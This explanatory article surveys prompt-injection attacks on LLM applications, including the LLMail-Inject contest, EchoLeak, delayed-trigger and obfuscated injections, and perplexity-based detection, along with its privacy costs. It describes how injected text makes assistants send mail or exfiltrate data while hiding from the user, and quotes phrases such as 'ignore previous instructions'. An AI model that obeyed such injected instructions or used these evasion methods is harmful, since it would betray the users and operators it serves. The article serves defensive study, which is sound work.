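# Detecting prompt injection in LLM applications, and the privacy cost of centralising prompts to do it

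## How an LLM application handles text, and what a detector does

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM application is software built around such a model, such as a shop's chatbot or an email assistant, and its operator is the company or person running it. The prompt is all the text the model receives for one response, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages and any documents the application has fetched. Prompt injection is text that someone puts in the prompt to make the model follow instructions the operator or user did not intend. An attacker can type this text directly or leave it in a web page or email for an application to fetch.

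The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software vulnerabilities, puts prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

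One common defence is a detector, which scores text for prompt injection and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The detector has to process a prompt to score it, and this raises a privacy problem because prompts can contain people's letters, medical questions and company files.

### One request through an email assistant

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to attack it. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. The organisers published the assistant's instructions along with the attacks, so readers can follow a request through the assistant from start to finish.

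Suppose the user asks for a summary of the two most recent emails. The application begins the prompt with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Here, it assigns the model the job of answering questions about received email and describes a tool for sending mail. To use the tool, the model must output a single line of JSON, a notation for structured data, with fields for the recipient and the body. The system prompt also repeats, in several wordings, that the model may send mail only when the user clearly asks, and never because a received email contains a request to do so.

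The application then adds the user's question, and a search program called a retriever fetches the emails. In the harder levels of the contest, the user asked about a topic and the retriever picked the ten most relevant messages, so an attacker also had to write an email that the search would find. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes the application as computing *F*(*p* || *d*), where *F* is the model, *p* is the instruction, *d* is the data, and || joins the second string to the end of the first.

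Before the model receives this text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, every message opens with a special token, followed by a header that names a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), then the content, then a closing token (OpenAI, 2025). The special tokens are numbers in the same list as all the other tokens, with 200006 opening a message and 200007 ending it.

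The model generates output from that list one token at a time until it produces a stopping token. One stopping token marks the end of a complete answer, and another marks the end of a tool call, which is also only text. In OpenAI's example, the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model outputs the name of a weather function and the name of the city. The application's code runs the function, appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) as a new message under the tool's role, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. An assistant can use the same loop to send email, which is more consequential than looking up the weather. Each tool result becomes part of the prompt for the next step, so any step that fetches something can add a stranger's text to the prompt.

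Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, argued in a conference talk that an injection used to produce a bad answer, but this loop now lets it start a chain of real actions (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Why instructions and data run together

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older kind of attack. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and a carelessly built website creates its SQL commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then get the database to run it. David C gives an LLM example in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The two attacks are alike in that software joins trusted commands and untrusted input into one string, and some of the input ends up working as a command.

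A programmer can stop SQL injection with a parameterised query, which gives the database a fixed command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database then treats the input only as a value, whatever it contains. An LLM has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data because, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone without authority can induce to use its own.

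The role labels in OpenAI's format mark where each message came from, but they don't supply the missing boundary. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a model's first step is to look up a list of numbers for each token, and that a conventional model uses the same list whether the token is in an instruction or in an email. The model has to infer the difference from context, which it learns to do only through training.

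That inference is shaky. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify from a model's internal activity which role label surrounded a piece of neutral text. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. If the labels determined how the models represented text, the probes should have classified these messages as tool text. Across four models, the probes still gave user text a probability of 76 to 88 percent on average, and tool text never more than 20 percent. Probes are an indirect measure, and the largest commercial models may do better than these four mid-sized ones, but the result fits the rest of the evidence.

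Training a model to rank its sources does help. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to rank system above developer, developer above user, and user above tool. Their rule starts with all possible responses and works down the ranks. At each rank it keeps only the responses that also satisfy that rank's instructions, unless none would be left, in which case it ignores that rank. When human testers attacked the model and adapted as they went, the share of cases in which it kept to the ranking rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. This is a large gain, but the ranking still failed in nearly 12 percent of cases. Read literally, the rule also allows any instruction in a tool result that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one, so the operator still has to write a prohibition like the one in the email assistant's system prompt.

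Zverev and colleagues changed the model's architecture instead. Their method applies a fixed 90-degree rotation to the numbers that represent each data token, so the same word is represented differently in an email than in an instruction. Of the approaches here, this comes closest to a real boundary between instructions and data, but it doesn't stop every attack. Averaged over several models, it reduced the success rate of indirect attacks from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark and from 45 to 36 percent on another.

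### Where a detector can sit

Because the model does not reliably keep instructions and data apart, an operator may want a separate component to detect prompt injection. The operator can run this detector on what the user types, before the application assembles the prompt. That would miss an injection in an email from a stranger, so an email assistant also needs a detector on retrieved content. The last chance to run one is after the model outputs a tool call and before the application's code executes it.

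Retrieved content is difficult to judge because ordinary email is full of instructions. One successful entry in the contest was a chatty note signed "Nate", who asked whether the reader had remembered to send a confirmation to a certain address, complained about the boss, and promised pizza and beer. The sender of a harmless email in the contest also requested a confirmation, asking a professor to "confirm your attendance at your earliest convenience". Nate's note can be recognised as an attack because it mentions "that cool tool you have available", which makes sense only if the note is addressed to the assistant. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that detectors should consider whom an instruction addresses and whether the user asked for the action, and should rely less on matching known phrases. David C similarly objects to lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a sentence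 endlessly.

Checking a model's proposed actions is easier than judging the text it reads. Suppose the user asked for a summary, and the model has output a call that sends mail to an address found only in a retrieved email. A detector can flag that mismatch without interpreting Nate's prose. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes a detector for email assistants that combines checks of this kind with a text classifier. Action checks miss an injection that only falsifies the summary, because it produces no tool call. A detector that compares the request with the emails and the proposed action also needs all of them at once, which is more private material than any single email.

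The operator decides what the application does when the detector flags a text. The application can block the email or the tool call. It can remove the suspicious passage and pass on the rest, provided the detector can identify where the attack begins and ends. It can also warn the user and ask for confirmation, or silently log the event for later study. Errors are more acceptable for some of these responses than for others, so Hashmi and colleagues compute one risk score and apply two thresholds to it, a looser one for sending cases to review and a stricter one for blocking an action or demanding confirmation.

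Even an imperfect detector makes the attacker's job harder. In the first phase of the contest, about 34,000 of the 183,000 emails that a defence flagged would have triggered the sending tool, while about 7,200 of the 180,000 that escaped detection did trigger it. Disguising an attack well enough to pass the detector often seems to make it less effective against the model.

An application can also be designed to resist prompt injection without a detector. Jacob and colleagues consider detectors too easy for a determined attacker to evade, so they split the application between two models. One reads the untrusted text and can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list. The other never sees the text and chooses the actions. A number cannot contain an instruction, and attack success fell to zero in their three case studies. However, the designer must know in advance which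 few facts the second model will need. The design therefore works for a shopping assistant that turns product reviews into scores, but less well for an assistant that has to reply to emails whose contents the designer cannot predict.

### Counting a detector's errors

A detector gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like an attack. It flags text that scores above a cutoff called the threshold. In an invented example, an assistant fetches 10,000 emails, and 100 of them contain an attack.

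| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless emails that it flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 90 out of 288, or 31 percent. More than two-thirds of flags are false alarms, despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless emails far outnumber attacks. If only one email in 10,000 were an attack, the same detector would flag about 220 harmless emails for each attack it caught. Accuracy, the share of all emails classified correctly, is misleading here because the detector in the table scores 97.9 percent, while one that never flagged anything would score 99 percent.

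Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but usually lowers recall too, so recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed 25,323 attacks that had triggered the sending tool, they set their detectors so that none flagged any of the harmless synthetic emails. Two versions of a commercial text classifier then had a recall of 60 and 68 percent, while a second LLM prompted to act as a judge had 99.4 percent. The detectors' true false-positive rates could still be above zero. The contest's calibration data included 300 synthetic emails, and a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1 percent would flag none of 300 harmless emails about one time in twenty.

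AUC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 99 of the 9,900 harmless emails score above every attack and the rest score below every attack. The AUC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch even one attack also flags those 99 emails.

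A classifier's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can look much better than its AUC. Hashmi and colleagues, who often report F1, used the contest data to predict whether a tool call, once triggered, would go to the address the attacker wanted. When they trained on the first phase and tested on the second, F1 was 0.94, and they take this as a sign that late stages of an attack are easier to predict. The AUC for the same task was 0.625. Most triggered calls do go to the attacker's address (roughly 34,700 of 41,200 in the first phase), and at that rate a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.91.

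### Embeddings, and what any detector needs

Many detectors work on an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A trained model produces these lists, which are hundreds or thousands of numbers long, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Send me the report" and "please forward the report to me" are close together, and a recipe for soup is far from both. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A classifier can learn which regions of that space tend to contain attacks. A detector can also store the embeddings of known attacks and flag any text whose embedding is close to one of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues did this in the second phase of the contest.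 They had an LLM paraphrase sentences from earlier successful attacks, measured how far the paraphrases were from the originals, and used those distances to decide how close a new sentence could be to an earlier attack before they blocked it. The method is not guaranteed to catch a sentence that an attacker rewords in a way the paraphrasing model would not.

Although an embedding consists only of numbers, a program needs the full text to compute it. Every detector described so far also needs the full text, so if it runs on another company's server, the text must be sent there. The text is sometimes kept after it has been scored. David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early ones leave traces. Developers also want prompts for training better detectors,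 and security teams want records of attacks to share with one another. Using a detector therefore involves deciding who can read prompts and who can keep them.

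## Direct and indirect prompt injection

Direct and indirect injection differ in who writes the injected text and who it harms. In direct injection, the application's user writes the text, and the operator is harmed. For example, a customer might type a message that makes a shop's chatbot reveal its system prompt or promise a refund the shop never offered. In indirect injection, a third party leaves the text in something the application will read later. The application fetches it when a user asks an innocent question, and the harm usually falls on the user or the user's employer.

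Perez and Ribeiro published an early study of direct prompt injection in 2022. They identified two types, as Reddy and Gujral recount in *EchoLeak* (2025): goal hijacking, where the model performs the attacker's task, and prompt leaking, where it reveals hidden instructions or data. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules.

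*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect attacks, notes that an indirect attacker cannot control whether or when an agent reads the planted text. But the attacker needs no account with the application, and Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the user may not even have to ask for anything. For example, an assistant that sorts new mail in the background would read a stranger's email on arrival.

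### A formal definition

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define prompt injection in terms of two tasks. The target task is what the user wants done. It consists of an instruction *s*ᵗ and data *x*ᵗ. The application sends the model the two joined together, written *s*ᵗ ⊕ *x*ᵗ. The injected task is what the attacker wants done, and it has its own instruction *s*ᵉ and data *x*ᵉ. An attack is a function *A* that combines the injected task with the original data to make compromised data *x*′:

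*x*′ = *A*(*x*ᵗ, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ)

The model now receives *s*ᵗ ⊕ *x*′, and the attack succeeds if the application performs the injected task instead of the target task. The attacker can put anything into the data but cannot change the instruction or the model.

In the email assistant that Abdelnabi and colleagues built, *s*ᵗ is the system prompt and the user's request for a summary, and *x*ᵗ is the text of the retrieved emails. In the note signed "Nate", *s*ᵉ is the instruction to send a confirmation, and *x*ᵉ is the address it should go to. *A* covers everything about how the note presents the injected task, including the complaint about the boss and the promise of pizza. The simplest *A* appends the injected task to the data.

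This definition makes attacks measurable, because a researcher can run one and check which task the model performed. But it fits some cases badly. "Instead of" is too strong, since an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would prefer the assistant to write the summary as well as send the email. The definition covers direct injection only where the operator supplies the instruction and the user's text counts as data, as in a translation service. In an open-ended chatbot, the user's message is part of the instruction, which Liu and colleagues assume the attacker cannot change. The definition also requires an injected instruction, so it excludes text that misleads the model with false information alone.

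### Channel, aim and form

An indirect injection can arrive through anything the application reads. Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites. In a document, the attacker can print the text in white on white or in a one-point font, which a person will not notice but a text extractor will pick up. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found injections in the code comments of web pages and in headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and a browser never displays. Injections can also arrive in tool results, such as search results and database records.

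Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. An injection that gets into these notes can affect later conversations, long after the email that carried it has gone. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that research teams demonstrated four attacks on AI agents within ten days in July 2026, including memory poisoning. Injections can also spread between agents, since one agent's output is often another's input. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in the metadata that messaging and social platforms use for link previews, so an assistant could receive one without opening the page.

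An attacker may want to steal data, trigger an action, alter an answer or extract the system prompt. The security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). A job applicant who hides a line in a CV wants only a more favourable answer. Injected prompts can also come from a reputable company. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had been using these prompts as an anti-abuse measure.

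A plain override injection tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and do something else. A fake completion supplies an invented answer to the user's request, so that the model treats the request as finished and moves on to the attacker's task. Liu and colleagues combined these tricks and found that the combination outperformed the existing attacks. An attacker can also obfuscate the instruction, for instance by encoding it as a string of letters and digits that a model can decode but a phrase filter will not recognise.

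A program can also write the injection. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. The program measures how far the model's output is from the response the attacker wants, then alters the text to reduce that distance. Some versions need full access to the model, while others only need to query it. The resulting string often reads as gibberish, which a perplexity-based detector can look for.

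The instruction can also wait for a trigger. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, built 896 pairs of injections. The two injections in each pair shared the same goal, document and tools, but one demanded immediate action and the other told the model to act when the user later did something ordinary, such as saying thanks. On average, models carried out the harmful action for 16.5 percent of the delayed instructions and 2.4 percent of the immediate ones. Closing words like "thanks" and "bye" worked best as triggers, and they come when the user has probably stopped paying attention. Delay also makes the attack harder to catch, because a check on the assistant's actions finds nothing wrong when the assistant reads the document. The harmful tool call comes a turn or more later.

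### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce content that its safety training would refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Sources differ on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and Google, in an April 2026 post on attacks in the wild, describes direct injection as a user "jailbreaking" a chatbot. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", distinguishes a jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards, from an injection, which exploits the model's inability to tell trusted instructions from other text.

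Willison's distinction is more useful for thinking about detectors. Someone who persuades a standalone model to explain how to make a poison has jailbroken it without overriding any operator's instructions. Nate's note is the opposite case. Sending a confirmation email is harmless in itself, so safety training gives the model no reason to refuse. The only problem is that the user never asked for it.

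Szczepaniak and colleagues divide a conventional prompt injection into a payload, the instruction itself, and an optional jailbreak, which persuades the model to follow it. Khodayari and colleagues found jailbreak-style language in 43 percent of the injections in the web pages they studied. A detector trained mainly on jailbreaks may therefore do well on these injections but miss one that politely asks for a confirmation.

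### Cases that strain the definitions

A user might paste a contract into a chatbot and ask for a summary, unaware that the contract contains hidden instructions. This looks like direct injection because the user submitted the text, but for assigning blame it is indirect, because someone else wrote the instructions and the user is the victim. The route still matters for defence, because a detector that runs only on retrieved content would miss the contract. An operator who suspends accounts for direct injection would also punish the wrong person.

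A prompt injection in a CV is similarly hard to classify. The applicant writes and uploads the hidden text, but the user of the screening application is the recruiter, so Zhang and colleagues treat the attack as indirect.

Legitimate emails that contain instructions are harder to classify because their wording can be the same as an attack's. The sentence "Please send the signed contract to Dana today," for example, could appear in either.

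| Who wrote it | What the user asked the assistant to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Send the contract | Harmless: this is the request |
| The user's manager, by email | Summarise new mail | Harmless, but the assistant should only report it |
| The user's manager, by email | Do what the manager's email asks | Harmless, and the assistant should act on it |
| A stranger hoping the assistant will obey | Summarise new mail | Attack |
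| An analyst quoting the stranger | Summarise the analyst's report | Harmless |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email in which their manager asks them to send a contract. If the assistant sends the contract, it has made a mistake, but nobody has attacked it. A detector that is given only the text of the manager's request lacks information about the author's purpose, which determines whether the request is an attack, and about what the user has authorised, which determines whether the assistant should act on it.

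*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested this problem on 8,400 emails. The emails were written in a professional style and came in two versions that differed by one clause. In the attack version, that clause claimed an authorisation the user had not given. The experiment also varied whether the user's request allowed the agent only to read or also to act. None of the emails contained the usual override phrases, and a widely used classifier distinguished the two versions little better than chance.

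An analyst who quotes an attack creates the opposite problem, because the wording is suspicious but the purpose is innocent. When Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known attack phrases, most of the results were educational material about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues had the same problem with the same archive, and confirmed only 12,075 of 27,860 matches (43 percent) as real injections. They counted a match as real if the text functioned as an instruction to a model, rather than describing or quoting one.

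That test works for a human reviewer, but quotation marks do not reliably stop a model from following the text inside them. If the model obeys the quoted instruction, the analyst has accidentally caused an injection. Flagging the analyst's report is a false positive if the standard is the analyst's intent, but it is more defensible if the standard is what the text might do to the model.

### EchoLeak

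The best-documented indirect injection against a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and other Microsoft applications. Researchers at the startup Aim Security found it in January 2025. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

The attacker only had to email an employee of the target organisation. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material. Instructions in the email made Copilot put sensitive information in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open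 a link, although they did have to use Copilot.

Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections like this. According to Reddy and Gujral, the email got past it because its author worded it as a normal business request to the human recipient. Two later safeguards, one that removed outside links from answers and one that restricted where images could come from, also failed. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have seen little more than a broken image.

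Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination found in EchoLeak and many earlier products: a system has access to private data, reads text from an attacker, and can send data out. Removing any one of these would stop this kind of theft, even if a detector missed the email.

Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, considered that very slow, Goldman reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had finished by the time Aim published in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system, although the attackers were researchers. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and nobody has reported evidence of criminals using the flaw.

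### Injections on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues made the broadest 2026 measurement of prompt injections that people have actually planted. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches through grouping and manual review. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Results from two search engines that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

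The largest group of these injections, 8,894, were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by demanding streams of random numbers or other useless output. Another 4,093 told models not to reuse personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Most were not attempts at theft, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts. An injection can count towards more than one aim. In the Common Crawl portion, about four-fifths came from the site's own operator, so much of this activity reflects disputes between website owners and the companies that scrape their sites. All of these still fit the definition of prompt injection because they are meant to make a model do something its user did not ask for, such as produce random numbers when asked for a summary.

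Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They presented each page in four formats and asked the models to summarise it. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models reading plain text did so most often, in 8 percent of runs. Keeping the page's code lowered the rate, probably because the code shows that the text is hidden, although part of the drop came from models failing on the longer input. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

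The counts are a lower bound because the search would miss disguised, non-English or unfamiliar wording and did not cover private email or most pages behind a login. The choice of search phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", also affects the finding that 99 percent of the injections tried to override the model's task directly.

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 CVs from the recruiting company hireEZ for hidden text instead of known phrases. About 1 percent contained what they call a hidden prompt injection, but more than 90 percent of those contained only data, such as an invisible list of skills. About 200 CVs at most contained an actual instruction. Only these are prompt injections under the formal definition of Liu and colleagues, although Jia and Gong worked on both papers. The rest resemble the keyword stuffing that applicants used against older screening software.

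Malicious use appears to be growing. Google repeated its search on several monthly archives and found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the underlying count, so the increase could be from a very small base. Most of what it saw looked like pranks or experiments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents.

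The low success rates of injections now on the web are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses test pages built around 32,187 injections from websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. On a sample of 1,024 tasks, mostly drawn from these pages, the injections' original wording succeeded between 0.49 and 4.00 percent of the time, depending on which of seven models ran the agent. A program then revised each failed injection in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. Success rose to 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5, and between 79 and 95 percent against the other five.

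## Detection by perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish, so a detector can flag any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Researchers found in 2023 that this works well against attack strings generated by programs. It works badly against injections that read like ordinary writing, such as Nate's note or the EchoLeak email.

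### The formula

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score a text, a program runs it through the model and records the probability of each token that actually came next. For a text *x* of *t* tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the standard formula:

PPL(*x*) = exp[ −(1/*t*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ]

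*p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token *i* given all the tokens before it. A less probable token has a larger negative logarithm. The formula averages these negative logarithms over the text, and the exponential then undoes the logarithm. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

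Suppose an email has 90 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, followed by ten odd ones, each with a probability of 0.001. The negative logarithms are about 2.303 and 6.908, so the average is (90 × 2.303 + 10 × 6.908) / 100 = 2.763, and the perplexity is exp(2.763), or about 16. Without the odd tokens it would be 10. Harmless emails vary by more than that, so a threshold low enough to catch this email would also flag many harmless ones. The ten odd tokens alone, however, have a perplexity of 1,000.

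Windowed scoring uses this difference by dividing the text into short stretches, called windows, and flagging the text if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold. This matters more as the text gets longer. In a 1,000-token email, the same ten odd tokens would raise the perplexity of the whole text only from 10 to about 10.5, but a ten-token window over them would still score 1,000. If the odd tokens fell across two windows, five in each, both windows would score only 100. Sliding the window along one token at a time avoids this and takes little extra computation, because the program has already computed the token probabilities. But a long text has many windows, and one strange but harmless stretch is enough to cause a false alarm.

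### Why machine-optimised strings score high

The best-known program for composing attack strings is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It typically starts with 20 exclamation marks after the attacker's request, then swaps tokens whether or not the result is readable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, includes an injection produced by a similar method that contains the words "cursor barr immense iodide ingresar Raf undo".

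There is also a theoretical reason to use perplexity here. As *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes, it is the optimal statistic for deciding whether a text came from the scoring model or from tokens drawn uniformly at random. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, each random token has a probability of 1/*V*, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is

*t* × (log *V* − log PPL(*x*)).

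For texts of a given length, perplexity contains all the information relevant to that decision. But an operator wants to know whether a text contains instructions that the user did not authorise, and the two questions have similar answers only when the attack looks like random tokens.

### Setting the threshold

Developers can use harmless text to set a perplexity threshold. Liu and colleagues took 100 clean samples for each task and chose a threshold that at most 1 percent of them exceeded. With so few samples, one or two unusual texts determine the threshold.

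A perplexity threshold can also be set from known attacks. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for part of a toolkit for LLM applications, describes a filter that computes the perplexity of the beginning and end of an input with GPT-2-large, a small model by current standards. Its default threshold, 1,845.65, is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts. Because the threshold was set from these prompts, catching 49 of the 50 is weak evidence that the filter would catch new attacks. Its false-positive rate of 0.04 percent on a set of harmless prompts is more informative.

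*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different LLMs are not comparable. An operator who changes the scoring model therefore has to set the perplexity threshold again.

### The 2023 experiments

Alon and Kamfonas used GCG to generate 1,407 attack prompts from 67 harmful requests, and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90 percent scored above 1,000, but some of the roughly 175,000 harmless prompts they also tested scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of those harmless prompts were very short, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length in tokens. An attack string makes a prompt longer, so high perplexity is more suspicious in a long prompt than in a short one.

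The best simple threshold, about 1,000, had an F2 score of 87.2 percent, and the classifier had 94.2 percent. F2 is a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working machine-generated attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. It also needs labelled attacks for training, whereas a simple threshold can be set using only harmless text.

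Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whole-text and windowed perplexity filters on GCG jailbreaks against five open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among plainly worded harmful requests, and used ten-token windows for the windowed filter. The whole-text filter let through at most 1 percent of the attacks on any model, and the windowed filter let through none. But on ordinary instructions, the whole-text filter had an average false-positive rate of about 6 percent, and the windowed filter about 9 percent, with a high of 16 percent on one model. Jain and colleagues considered this too high for blocking prompts outright, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

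Jain and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to the filter by adding low perplexity to the optimiser's objective. With a weight of 0.1 on low perplexity, the attacks almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20 percent passed the windowed one. Higher weights made the attacks ineffective. Shortening the attack string from 20 tokens to ten raised the attack's success rate from 32 to 52 percent and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17 to 32 percent. They concluded that evading the filter was hard with the optimisers of the time, though an attacker does not have to use this kind of optimiser.

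Both studies concerned jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues tested perplexity on prompt injection, using their combined attack, which consists of a fake completion plus an override. With Llama-2-13b-chat as the scoring model, the whole-text filter missed an average of 94 percent of attacks across the seven target tasks (range 77 to 100 percent), and the windowed filter missed an average of 80 percent (range 40 to 99 percent). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the text, which remains good after the injection.

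The windowed filter performed worst, missing 99 percent of injections, when the harmless data consisted of ungrammatical sentences, social media posts or text messages. This is probably because such data already has high perplexity, so the threshold has to be high, and an injected instruction in tidy English falls well below it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The Google DeepMind paper tested a perplexity filter on indirect injections. The attacker planted an email meant to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. One attack method, Beam Search, added gibberish to the email, while two others, Actor Critic and TAP, produced readable instructions. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the filter caught 75 percent of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable attacks on either model.

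When Google DeepMind also tested the filter on Gemini 2.0, even the Beam Search attacks succeeded 97.8 percent of the time, and the readable TAP attacks succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. Results for the two generations of Gemini often conflicted, so the good result on Gemini 1.5 is not a reliable guide to later models.

A July 2026 comparison, *PVDetector*, used an assistant that was supposed to discuss only recipes. The attacks tried to make it answer unrelated requests from either Alpaca, a set of general instructions, or MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The experimenters set the perplexity threshold on 100 harmless recipe queries, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent. On the remaining queries, the rate was between 0.3 and 2.9 percent. The table gives the filter's recall across three models.

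| Attack | Alpaca instructions | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore earlier text | 52–65% | 1–5% |
| Fake completion | 22–66% | 0–5% |
| Combined attack | 35–76% | 0–6% |
| GCG string | 97–100% | 50–73% |

As in the earlier studies, the filter was much better at catching GCG strings than readable attacks. The results differed between the two columns even though the attack techniques were the same, so the filter was responding largely to the request that accompanied the attack. Exam questions tend to be longer than the general instructions, which would dilute any odd tokens in a whole-text score. The moderate recall on Alpaca may therefore come more from short, off-topic requests than from any sign of injection.

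Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul of the security company Trend Micro computed GPT-2 perplexities for a public dataset of injections and harmless prompts in *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*. They found the two distributions "nearly inseparable", but caution that they used a single dataset and that another scoring model might give different results. They also trained a simple classifier on the words in the same prompts, and it had precision and recall of about 0.96, so the wording did distinguish the attacks from the harmless text in a way that perplexity did not capture.

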